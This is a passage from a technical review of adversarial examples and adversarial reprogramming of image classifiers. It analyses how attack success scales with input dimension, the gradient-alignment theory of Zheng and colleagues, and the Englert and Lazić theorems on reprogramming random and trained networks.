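These experiments used small, old networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them by attention. After adversarial training, their best small model correctly classified 50.2 per cent of 224 by 224 test images when an attacker could change each value by up to 4/255, and their best large model 56.3 per cent. Testing the models on larger images raised this robust accuracy. They call this surprising because the same limit per value allows a stronger attack on a larger image.

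The result shows that vulnerability to an l-infinity attack need not increase with resolution. But it doesn't test the law directly, because the model was trained at one size and only the test images got larger. Some of the gain could also come from better ordinary accuracy at the higher resolution, since robust accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly.

Attacks did get easier at higher resolution when newer networks were trained separately at each resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the mean squared error (MSE) needed for 90 per cent success fell by a factor of about 6 to over 20 as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side. It would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the l2 length needed had stayed constant.

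### Attacks on part of the input

An attacker may control only some of the input values, just as a program may cover only part of an image. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept each model's input dimension d fixed and varied the number k of values that the attack could change. They found that the success rate is approximately

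F(ε × (k/d)^(1/q)),

where F is an increasing function that doesn't depend on k, and q again satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l-infinity budget, q is 1, so the budget counts in proportion to the fraction of values under the attacker's control. For an l2 budget, it counts in proportion to the square root of that fraction.

They tested the formula with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where d is 150,528. For each image they picked k input values at random and ran 16 steps of PGD on those values alone. They tried 32 budgets and 32 values of k on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 photographs. They adjusted the step size for each setting because some standard choices left the perturbation well short of its budget.

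The success rates for different k formed separate curves when plotted against ε, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against ε(k/d)^(1/q). An attacker who can alter a tenth of the input values thus needs ten times the l-infinity budget to succeed as often as one who can alter all of them, but only about 3.2 times the l2 budget. This relation could be used to estimate a risk without testing it directly. For example, if an attacker can alter 50 of 500 sensor readings by up to 0.1 each, the success rate should be about the same as for an attacker who can alter all 500 by up to 0.01.

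Godfrey and colleagues also report that success dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the values. This is compatible with the tenfold budget, because if the budget is far more than a full attack needs, a tenth of it is still enough. The threshold therefore depends on the budget and on how fragile the network is, and a more robust network could resist an attack on a much larger share of its input. The success rate never falls to zero because it includes images that the model got wrong before any attack, about 27 per cent for ResNet-50.

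The formula follows from a linear model with score w·x + b. The smallest change that brings the score to zero, using only the k chosen values, has an lp norm of

|w·x + b| / ‖w_k‖_q,

where w_k contains the k weights on those values. A random choice of k out of d weights includes, on average, a fraction k/d of the total of |w_i|^q. Taking the q-th root shows that ‖w_k‖_q is about (k/d)^(1/q) times the norm of all the weights. The attacker's reach shrinks by the same factor.

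The argument does not hold for an l1 budget. The attacker then does best to change only the input value with the largest weight, so the result depends on whether the random choice includes a very large weight. The simple formula fitted the experiments less well in this case. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction based on the largest of k random numbers, which worked better for the smallest k but overcorrected for larger ones. Choosing the values at random is a limitation under the other budgets too, because an attacker who picks the most influential values should need fewer of them.

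Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attack on k of a model's input values is effectively equivalent to an attack on data with only k dimensions. This holds only if the gradient entries stay the same size. A model built for fewer inputs has larger entries, at least at initialisation. With entries of 1/√d, changing k values by ε each moves the loss by

ε × k/√d,

which becomes ε√d when k = d. Controlling fewer values is therefore a much greater handicap than facing a model with fewer inputs, as the loss change an attacker can cause shows.

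| Change from a full attack on a 224 by 224 image | Fixed l-infinity budget | Fixed l2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack on a model built for 32 by 32 images | falls to 1/7 | no change |
| Same model, but only 3,072 of its 150,528 values | falls to 1/49 | falls to 1/7 |

By the same expression, changing k = 3,072 values by ε moves the loss by about 55ε in a model with 3,072 input values but only 7.9ε in one with 150,528. A larger input is therefore a disadvantage for an attacker who can't use the extra values, although a program would also have to work on many inputs whose gradients point in different directions.

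## Fourteen attempts to reprogram image classifiers

A single program has to work on every image of the new task, so its training follows the average of the images' input gradients. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) built a theory of reprogramming on that average in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. They concluded that reprogramming works better when the gradients of different images point in similar directions and when the input has more dimensions.

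The work began when the researchers failed to reprogram CWNet, a small convolutional network they had trained to read handwritten Chinese digits, to read Arabic digits. They had expected this to be easy because the two tasks are so similar, but it failed with every training setting they tried. The same method worked on AlexNet, which had learned to classify photographs.

### A first-order model

Take n labelled images of the new task and surround each with a blank frame. For image i, let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the frame values, where a low loss means that the network favours the original label that stands for the right answer. If the program δ is small, the average loss is roughly

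L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g,

where g is the average of the n gradients and L(0) is the loss with the frame left blank. Each value of the program can lie between −1 and 1, the full pixel range. As with a single adversarial example, the best choice is to move every value to its limit, but here in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss then falls by ‖g‖₁, the l1 norm of the average gradient.

The average gradient can be small even if every individual gradient is large, because the gradients may cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure the cancellation with the gradient alignment

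r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of the ‖g_i‖₁),

which is 0 when the gradients cancel completely and 1 when they don't cancel at all. The predicted fall in the loss is therefore r times the average l1 norm of the individual gradients. Zheng and colleagues expect both factors to grow with the input dimension d. They say that the l1 norm grows in proportion to d, and that alignment should rise because random gradients in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

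They extend the formula to other limits on the program. If the program's lp norm is at most ε, the loss falls by ε‖g‖_q, with q defined as for adversarial examples. The claim about dimension therefore depends on the limit. Under a fixed l2 limit, the relevant norm of an individual gradient doesn't grow with d at initialisation, so the formula predicts no gain from a larger input unless alignment rises.

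### Whether the two factors grow with dimension

The l1 norm of the gradient is proportional to the number of values only if the gradient's entries keep the same size. This is reasonable to assume when a program covers more of the input to one fixed model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that in a model with a larger input, the entries are smaller at initialisation and the l1 norm grows only as √d. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 images would then multiply the predicted fall in the loss by 7 instead of 49, if alignment and the share of the image that the program covers stayed the same.

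Zheng and colleagues make a more basic error in their argument about alignment when they state that orthogonal gradients are enough to make r equal to 1. Their example is (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), whose average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has an l1 norm of 1, the same as each gradient. The norm is preserved only because the two gradients have no non-zero coordinate in common. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their average, (1, 0), has an l1 norm of 1 while each gradient has an l1 norm of 2, so r is 0.5. r is 1 only if no coordinate of the gradient is positive for one image and negative for another.

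Random gradients fail that condition badly. Suppose every entry of every gradient comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Averaging over n images divides the typical size of each entry by √n, so

r ≈ 1/√n.

The number of coordinates multiplies the numerator and denominator of r equally, so it cancels. With 5,000 images, r would be about 0.014 whether each image had 3,072 values or 150,528. A higher dimension brings r closer to 1/√n but doesn't raise it. Gradients in a real network aren't independent, and their alignment might still change with d, but near-orthogonality is not a reason to expect that.

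### The fourteen tasks

Zheng and colleagues used three networks. CWNet has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The other two, AlexNet and the more recent EfficientNet, are standard ImageNet classifiers. Some networks were trained on ImageNet, some on MNIST digits or the ten Chinese digits in the HCL2000 character dataset, and some had random weights. All of them took 224 by 224 colour images, so the input dimension d was always 150,528. Smaller images were padded with zeros.

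The first ten original labels stood for the ten new classes in order. For ImageNet networks, Zheng and colleagues discarded the other 990 outputs. They trained each program on 5,000 images for 100 passes, in batches of 50. Each update moved every program value by 0.005 in the direction that lowered the average loss. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 test images. Training took about 500,000 image evaluations per program, compared with the 24 million that Elsayed and colleagues used for digits, which may partly explain why accuracy on digits was closer to 90 than 97 per cent.

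In the table, accuracies are percentages, and "before" and "after" refer to the training of the program.

| Original task | New task | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 5.3 | 98.1 | 0.184 | 0.211 |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 2.5 | 97.2 | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 14.3 | 90.6 | 0.175 | 0.203 |
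| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 11.6 | 90.1 | 0.290 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet | 10.2 | about 50 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3 | 46.0 | 0.136 | 0.113 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 12.8 | 49.1 | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 9.5 | 45.3 | 0.164 | 0.136 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 9.9 | 21.8 | 0.921 | 0.053 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 9.9 | 19.1 | 0.928 | 0.048 |
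| None | MNIST | AlexNet | 11.8 | 20.5 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| None | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 9.0 | 28.7 | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| None | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| None | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.069 | 0.057 |

Input dimension was the same in all fourteen attempts, yet accuracy ranged from 9.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 98.1 per cent. A large input is therefore not enough to make a network easy to repurpose. AlexNet provides the cleanest comparison because the architecture, input size, frame and MNIST images stayed the same while the weights changed. It reached 90.1 per cent after training on ImageNet, 21.8 per cent after training on Chinese digits and 20.5 per cent with random weights.

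Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the network has learned a complicated function. A network trained on a small, simple dataset may learn a simple function even if it has many layers, because several layers end up doing nearly the same thing. This would explain AlexNet's failure after training on only 7,000 images of Chinese digits.

Another possible reason is that digits padded to 224 by 224 pixels are blank almost everywhere. An MNIST digit takes up 784 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.6 per cent. A network trained on such images has never had to use the area where the frame goes, so its response to a pattern there is largely a by-product of what it learned in the centre. Enlarging the training digits to fill the image would have shown how much this matters. Without that test, the comparison doesn't separate the complexity of the original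 task from how much of the input carried information during training.

Similarity between the tasks didn't help. Networks trained on photographs learned to read Chinese digits almost perfectly, while networks trained on Chinese digits failed on Arabic ones. Zheng and colleagues also compared each network's accuracy before and after they trained the program, and they conclude that the initial match between labels and classes has no relevant effect. The two best programs started from accuracies of 5.3 and 2.5 per cent. The conclusion may be too broad, because no task started above 14.3 per cent, so the effect of a good initial match wasn't tested.

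They also don't think a better label mapping would have made the failed attempts succeed. The failed networks gave almost all the new images one of a few labels, so matching labels to classes by frequency could help with at most three of the ten classes.

A network trained on digits isn't always hard to reuse, however. In their 2026 work on learnability, Ye and colleagues used two small networks trained on upright MNIST digits to tell odd digits from even ones in images turned by 90 degrees. Their input map could only rotate the image, by one of four angles, and their label mapping could assign each of the ten digits to odd or even. With 50 labelled examples, both networks had error rates below 1 per cent. Without the rotation, the error rate was still above 35 per cent with 3,200 examples. The new task is very close to the original, and the rotation undoes the only difference in the images.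 An added frame can't do anything similar for Chinese and Arabic digits, so simple training data may limit some kinds of program much more than others.

### Alignment before and after training the program

Across the fourteen tasks, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the alignment measured after the program's last update. Zheng and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the alignment measured at the start. The main exceptions to a positive relationship were the two networks trained on Chinese digits, which had by far the highest initial alignment, over 0.92, but classified only about a fifth of the Arabic digits correctly.

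Zheng and colleagues explain that images in a blank frame tend to get the same label, so the first gradients aren't informative. These gradients can even be misleading. Suppose a linear classifier gives class 1 nearly all the probability for every image, and each class score depends on its own set of program values. An image from any other class then needs a lower score for class 1 and a higher score for its own class. The gradients for images from classes 5 and 8, for example, agree about class 1 and otherwise involve different program values, so nothing cancels and r is 1. But because the model is linear, the program can only stop it from favouring class 1.

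Once it has done so, the average gradient in this example falls to zero, although most images may still have the wrong label. Measuring alignment later therefore removes a false signal. The early measurement still has some value, since the correlation between initial alignment and accuracy in the table is about 0.87 if we leave out the two networks trained on Chinese digits. But one of those two is the failure that Zheng and colleagues set out to explain, and it would have ranked as the most promising case in a forecast based on initial alignment.

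Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. The user knows the alignment only after training the program, and can test the program directly by then.

The late correlation would be expected even if alignment did nothing to cause success, because higher accuracy leaves fewer gradients to cancel one another and so raises alignment. An image that the network classifies correctly with high confidence has a loss gradient close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to either side of the ratio r. If only m images are still misclassified, and their gradients are random and independent, r is about 1/√m. With 5,000 images, an accuracy of 98 per cent leaves 100 errors and gives r ≈ 0.10, while an accuracy of 20 per cent leaves 4,000 errors and gives r ≈ 0.016.

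This effect can't be the whole explanation. If r covers all 5,000 training images, the measured values (0.19 to 0.21 in successful tasks and 0.03 to 0.06 in failed ones) are two to four times what chance would give, so the gradients do share some direction. Still, the effect means that the correlation of 0.98 overstates the support for a causal role.

The theory also suggests looking at the start of training rather than the end. At the best possible program, every entry of the average gradient is zero except where a program value has reached its limit of −1 or 1, since otherwise a small change to that value would still lower the loss. A large average gradient at the end is therefore a sign that the program could still be improved or that the limits on its values prevent further improvement. Zheng and colleagues also report only r and not the average l1 norm of the individual gradients, the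 other part of their formula, through which d is supposed to have its effect.

Differences between the three groups of tasks account for most of the correlation. It doesn't hold within the middle group, where accuracy fell from 49.1 per cent at an alignment of 0.091 to 46.0 at 0.113 and 45.3 at 0.136. Alignment separated programs that worked from programs that failed, but it was a poor guide to which of two similar programs was better.

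Zheng and colleagues revised their paper in March 2023, a few months after Englert and Lazić published their objection. The revision, which *Information Sciences* published that June, neither cites nor addresses the objection.

### Programs of three sizes

To test the effect of input dimension, Zheng and colleagues used square frames 64, 128 and 224 pixels wide on the four tasks in which ImageNet networks had successfully classified digits. The second column gives the number of free pixels per colour channel around a 28 by 28 MNIST digit, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

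| Frame width | Free pixels (MNIST) | MNIST, EfficientNet | MNIST, AlexNet | Chinese digits, EfficientNet | Chinese digits, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,312 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| 128 | 15,600 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| 224 | 49,392 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 |

With three colour channels, the MNIST programs had 9,936, 46,800 and 148,176 values. The smallest did somewhat worse than a program of about 13,400 values that Elsayed and colleagues had used to reach 83 per cent on a different network. The number of free pixels for the Chinese digits is uncertain, because those images are 64 by 64 pixels, which would leave no room in the smallest frame, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they fitted the program in.

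Accuracy rose with every increase in frame size, but Zheng and colleagues judge that size matters much less than alignment, because small frames already worked fairly well. The largest gain from a bigger frame was 20 percentage points, compared with a spread of 89 points across the fourteen tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in the network, its original training and the new images all at once, whereas the frame test changed only the frame size. Zheng and colleagues also ran the frame test only on tasks that had already succeeded with the largest frame. For EfficientNet on MNIST, the bigger frame cut the error rate from 29.4 to 9.4 per cent, a substantial improvement for a user.

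The same test can be used to check the claim that alignment rises with dimension. EfficientNet's alignment before training hardly changed as the frame grew, measuring 0.173, 0.182 and 0.175 for MNIST, and 0.186, 0.185 and 0.184 for the Chinese digits. AlexNet's rose from 0.167 to 0.290 for MNIST and from 0.161 to 0.193 for the Chinese digits. EfficientNet's accuracy therefore improved with hardly any change in initial alignment, as one would expect if a larger program helps mainly by adding gradient entries of similar size.

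The first-order model does not account for the extra examples that a larger program may need. The 2026 bound of Ye and colleagues is uninformative here, because with 5,000 examples its limit on the extra error is above 100 per cent even for the smallest frame. The 5,000 images were still enough for the largest program to do best in every case.

The frame test varied program size while d stayed at 150,528. With the model fixed, the l1 norm of the gradients should grow roughly in proportion to the number of values in the program, which increases fifteenfold from the smallest MNIST program to the largest. The result supports the statement that larger programs work better on a given network, but the abstract makes a broader claim about inputs of higher dimensionality.

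### What an average gradient leaves out

A first-order theory of reprogramming uses an approximation that is linear only in the program. The gradient g_i still depends on the image, so the same program can raise one score for one image and a different score for another. This is why the theory is compatible with the fact that no program can make a linear model do a new task. But the theory averages over the images and keeps only the total fall in the loss. That total can't be used to tell whether a program separates the new classes or merely evens out the predictions, which is possible in a linear model too.

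The approximation also covers far too large a range. With entries of 1/√d, a single gradient for a 224 by 224 image has an l1 norm of about 388. At an alignment of 0.2, the formula predicts that a full-strength program would lower the loss by 78. But guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, and the loss can't go below zero. The formula makes more sense for a single update of 0.005 per value. After each update, some units switch on or off, and the gradients change. Whether a program succeeds depends on the gradients along the whole path, but r reflects only those at the first and last points.

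*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that accounts for the differences between images. It treats the reprogrammed model as a very wide network, which behaves almost linearly in its trainable parameters. For each training image, the theory uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to those parameters. The dot products of each pair of gradients form a matrix, and the paper's upper bound on the training error approaches zero as the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix grows.

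If two images have identical output gradients, two rows of the matrix are identical and the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the bound does not guarantee that training will succeed. Good reprogramming in this theory therefore requires output gradients that differ between images. This is compatible with alignment because Zheng and colleagues use gradients of the loss, which already take each image's correct answer into account. Two images with the same output gradient but different answers have conflicting loss gradients. For images with different answers, the loss gradients can agree only if the output gradients differ in a way that lets one change to the program move each image's output towards its correct answer.

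The evidence for the eigenvalue theory is mixed. Chung and colleagues made three kinds of network deeper and found that the smallest eigenvalue for the original model rose in all three. For one kind, plain convolutional networks, the losses on the original and new tasks didn't fall together as predicted. They attribute this to one of their assumptions, which they found didn't hold for those networks.

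Chung and colleagues also tried to reprogram networks that took 32 by 32 colour images and had learned ten ImageNet classes. They placed 24 by 24 versions of CIFAR-10 photographs in a trainable frame and trained a linear label mapping along with it. Accuracy was between 7 and 16 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they replaced the frame with a fully connected layer, which can recombine all the pixels of the photograph, accuracy rose to between 38 and 48 per cent.

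The frame had only 1,344 values, less than 1 per cent as many as the largest MNIST frame on a 224 by 224 image. Its failure is consistent with a small network input making reprogramming harder, but equally consistent with the program having too few values. The networks had also been trained on ten classes of photographs instead of 1,000, which Zheng and colleagues say could be enough to make a program fail.

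## Reprogramming networks with random weights

Most untrained networks scored poorly in the 2018 and 2021 experiments, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) repeated the usual conclusion that reprogramming fails on them. Englert and Lazić proved that random weights alone don't prevent reprogramming. If a random two-layer network has no more hidden units than inputs, and the input is large enough, some program makes it do a simple new task almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs, however large the input is.

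### The network and the task

The network has d inputs, k hidden units and one output:

N(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x).

Here ψ is the ReLU function, and the network classifies x by the sign of N(x). Each entry of the weight vectors w_j comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each output weight a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. An image of length √d, whose entries have a typical size of 1, gives each hidden unit an input of typical size 1.

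The new task is to tell a noisy black-and-white picture from its noisy negative. Let φ be a vector of length 1 whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 at random. Its image starts as yρφ, and then the sign of each entry is flipped independently with probability 1/2 − τ. Here ρ is the length of the image, and τ sets the difficulty. At τ = 1/2 no entry flips, and near τ = 0 the image is almost pure noise. Englert and Lazić took this model from earlier work on robustness. It was inspired by MNIST, because most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white.

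The average of φ·x is 2τρy, so anyone who knows φ can solve the task by checking the sign of φ·x. The reprogrammer has to get the same answer from a network whose random weights are frozen.

### Silencing half of the hidden units

Each hidden unit switches on mainly for one of the two classes and then raises or lowers the output, depending on the sign of its output weight. This gives four kinds of unit.

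| Output weight | Class that switches the unit on | Effect on the answer | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Helpful | Leaves it alone |
| Positive | Negative | Unhelpful | Switches it off |
| Negative | Negative | Helpful | Leaves it alone |
| Negative | Positive | Unhelpful | Switches it off |

All four kinds are equally common in a random network. Without a program, the helpful and unhelpful contributions cancel on average, and the network is right about half the time.

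If the user adds a program p to every image, unit j receives w_j·x + w_j·p, and the second term acts as its threshold. Englert and Lazić first choose the thresholds they want and put them in a list p′. A helpful unit gets 0. If there are u unhelpful units, each gets −√(d/u), which is about −√(2d/k) because roughly half of the units are unhelpful. They then look for a program that produces these thresholds, which means solving

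Wp = p′,

where W is the matrix with the k weight vectors as its rows.

This is a system of k equations in d unknowns, and the proof uses the condition k ≤ d to solve it. With random weights and k ≤ d, the rows of W are linearly independent with probability 1, so the system has a solution whatever thresholds p′ contains. With more units than inputs, it generally has no solution. The construction is stricter than necessary, because an unhelpful unit needs only a sufficiently negative threshold, not an exact one. A count of how often random vectors all lie on one side of a plane suggests that suitable programs still exist up to about k = 4d/3, though they may be extremely long.

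In a closely related setting, *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) keeps the weights random and trains only the biases, which can be seen as constant inputs to the units. A program can produce any set of first-layer biases when k ≤ d, but only some sets when k > d.

The same equation gives the program's length. The list p′ has length √d, because u entries of size √(d/u) have squares that add up to d. When k is much smaller than d, W hardly changes the length of the relevant vectors, so the program also has length about √d. For d = 150,528 and k = 388, the two lengths should agree to within about 5 per cent. As k approaches d, W shrinks vectors in some directions almost to zero, and the program needed to compensate can become very long.

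### Width against input dimension

The main result, Corollary 1, describes what happens as d grows. Suppose that k grows as d^η_k, that ρ grows no faster than d^η_ρ, and that 1/τ tends to infinity but no faster than d^η_τ, with all three exponents between 0 and 1. If

η_ρ < 1 − η_k/2 and η_τ < η_k/2,

then for large enough d the expected accuracy is as close to 100 per cent as desired. The expectation is over both the random weights and the examples.

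The condition on ρ ensures that the program can turn off the unhelpful units. An image of length ρ gives a unit an input of typical size ρ/√d, and the program lowers that input by about √(2d/k). The unit stays off for nearly all images only if ρ is much smaller than d/√k. The condition on τ comes from the helpful units, which together approximate φ·x. Because they are a random sample, their combined output has a relative error of about 1/√k, and τ must be larger than that. A wider network can therefore handle a noisier task, but it needs a longer program relative to the image.

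If k = √d and ρ = d^0.7, the corollary applies as long as 1/τ grows more slowly than d^0.25, because the exponent of ρ may be anything below 0.75. The program's length is then about √d, or d^−0.2 times the length of the image. That ratio is 20 per cent for d = 3,072 and 9 per cent for d = 150,528.

In this example, the entries of the image grow with d, unlike real pixel values. The network has no biases of its own, so dividing both the image and the program by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. The result therefore also covers images of fixed brightness, with a program that gets fainter as d grows.

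However, the saving comes from having many more inputs than hidden units. When k is much smaller than d, a program of length L shifts the input of each of the k units by about L/√k. When k is much larger than d, the average shift is at most about L/√d. An image produces typical unit inputs of ρ/√d in both cases, so the program in the narrow network has an advantage of √(d/k), or about 20 in the example. If the width grew in proportion to d, that advantage would stop growing, and the corollary would require images shorter than the program.

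The theorem also assumes that the program may change every input value. If it may change only s of them, the user must solve the equation with s columns of W, so the condition becomes k ≤ s. Those columns stretch a vector by only about √(s/d), so the program must be √(d/s) times as long to compensate, and each changed value must move d/s times as far. Godfrey and colleagues found the same scaling for adversarial examples. The construction therefore requires a program size of at least k, and input values that the program can't change don't count toward it.

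The input dimension d can need to be very large for the guarantee to hold. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy requires about 12,600 hidden units, even if no entry flips. At k = √d and ρ = d^0.7, that means about 160 million input values, or a colour image about 7,300 pixels wide. For d = 150,528 and k = 388, the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is loose, though. When no entry flips, every helpful unit that switches on moves the output in the right direction, and a rough normal approximation for the same d and k gives an accuracy of about 94 per cent even with 40 per cent of the entries flipped.

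Englert and Lazić obtained a similar result for two overlapping Gaussian clouds of examples, so the theorem isn't limited to black-and-white pictures. The theorem requires knowing the weights and φ. It shows that a good program exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

### How long training can defeat every program

A random network is easy to repurpose in this way because it contains all four kinds of unit. Englert and Lazić also proved that training can remove this variety.

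Englert and Lazić considered data in which two examples have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class, and never otherwise. They trained the same kind of two-layer network, of any width, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At the start, the absolute value of each unit's output weight must equal the length of its input weight vector, and each class must have at least one unit that responds to it with the right sign. As training continues indefinitely, every unit whose weights don't become negligible compared with the rest ends up pointing in one of two directions, v₊ or v₋. The vector v₊ is the shortest one whose dot product with every positive example is at least 1, and v₋ is defined the same way for the negative examples. Earlier proofs of this convergence needed very small starting weights, but Englert and Lazić showed that this condition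 is unnecessary.

However many units it has, the network now gives the same answers as one with two units:

ψ(v₊·x) − ψ(v₋·x).

Suppose the new task points the other way, so that its positive examples usually have a smaller dot product with v₊ than with v₋. A program adds v₊·p to the input of one unit and v₋·p to that of the other. If v₊·p is the smaller of the two, the program makes matters worse for the positive examples, and the network gets nearly all of them wrong. If v₋·p is smaller, the same happens to the negative examples. Either way one class is lost, and accuracy can't exceed

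1/2 + 1/2 × exp(−2dτ²c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ.

For τ = 0.1 and c = −0.1, this limit is 77 per cent at d = 3,072 and practically 50 per cent at d = 150,528. With τ and c fixed, a larger input makes failure more certain here because the random flips average out and almost every example of a class falls on the expected side.

The theorem allows either label mapping, but the user must fix it before seeing the task. Each mapping fails for the half of all directions φ that point the wrong way. If the user can swap the two labels after seeing the task, the condition no longer applies, and a program that keeps both units switched on could succeed. So the result mainly shows that a program can't reverse the answer in such a network, whereas in a random network the same construction works for any φ with the labels fixed.

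This fits Zheng and colleagues' failures to reprogram networks trained on a few thousand simple characters, since those networks may also have learned many copies of a few features. It doesn't prove that explanation, because those networks had several layers and were trained for a finite time, and Englert and Lazić left an experimental test of long training to future work.

### Six untrained image classifiers

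Englert and Lazić ran their experiments on deep convolutional networks, which their theorem doesn't cover. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 units for 150,528 input values, so even the condition k ≤ d fails.

All six networks had random weights and contained batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer keeps a running mean and variance of each signal that reaches it, and after training it uses them to shift and rescale the signal. In an untrained network, the software's default values are a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the layers do almost nothing. Englert and Lazić instead passed one batch of 50 images of random pixels through each network and recorded the actual means and variances. They then froze the whole network, including these values.

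In a plain ReLU network with equally wide layers and weights of variance 1/n, where n is the width, each layer halves the mean squared signal. After 50 layers the signals are about 33 million times smaller, so all classes get nearly the same probability whatever the image or program. A ResNet's shortcuts change this calculation, but they don't keep the scale constant either. Unsuitable scaling is a likely reason earlier attempts to reprogram untrained networks mostly failed, as Elsayed and colleagues had suspected.

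Englert and Lazić combined digits and programs in two ways. They either placed a resized digit in the middle of the program, as in 2018, or enlarged the digit to full size and blended it with the program:

v × image + (1 − v) × program.

They trained each program for 20 passes through the 60,000 MNIST digits, which takes 1.2 million image evaluations, a twentieth of the number used in 2018. They matched the ten digits to the first ten of 1,000 classes. Each figure below is the average test accuracy, in per cent, over five networks with fresh random weights. The frame column gives the best result over nine digit sizes, and the other columns use an image weight v of about 4.6 per cent. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST handwritten Japanese characters.

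| Untrained network | Digits in a frame | Digits, blended | Fashion-MNIST, blended | Kuzushiji-MNIST, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 38.2 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

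Blending accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier work. With a framed digit about a tenth as wide as the image, close to the proportions used in 2018, untrained Inception V3 reached 77 per cent, up from 45 in 2018, and the 101-layer ResNet reached 78, up from 18. The 50-layer ResNet V2 fell from 93 per cent to 77. The training settings also differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of normalisation.

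Accuracy also depended on the weight of the image relative to the program. At an image weight of 0.1 per cent, no network exceeded 13.2 per cent on digits. At 46 per cent, EfficientNet reached 95.1 per cent, but the other five had fallen to between 24 and 65 per cent. The theorem predicts such a decline, because a program that is too weak relative to the image can't switch off the unhelpful units. But at the weight used in the table, the program counts about 20 times as much as the image, so the experiments don't test the small programs that the theorem allows when d is much larger than k. Englert and Lazić also didn't vary the input size of any network.

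Some averages also combine programs that worked well with others that hardly worked at all. For example, with framed digits almost half as wide as the image, EfficientNet's five programs averaged 51.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 45 points.

A program with very few choices works poorly on a network with random weights. Ye and colleagues repeated their odd-or-even task with untrained versions of their two small networks, again allowing only four rotations of the image and a free label mapping. With 3,200 labelled examples, the error rates were 44 and 51 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the trained networks. A rotation can line up an image with features a network has already learned, but it can't set thresholds one by one, as a large added pattern can.

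### Adversarial examples in random networks

Random networks are also easy to fool, which takes a much smaller change to the input than reprogramming does. A step of roughly constant length can reverse the sign of the output, as in the convolutional networks of Daniely and Mehalel. For an image of length √d, the step is about 1.8 per cent of the image's length when d = 3,072 and 0.26 per cent when d = 150,528, ignoring constant factors.

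In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved this up to logarithmic factors for fully connected networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. For most digits, which had a length of 28, they found an adversarial example only a few units away.

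Later theorems removed the restriction to shrinking layers. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covers ReLU networks with anywhere from somewhat more hidden units than inputs up to a limit that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, provided their widths don't differ too much. Both proofs show that the network is almost linear over the distance the attacker has to move the input.

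That left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that they aren't. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and covers many kinds of unit besides ReLUs. It requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. The step may have to grow with d, though arbitrarily slowly.

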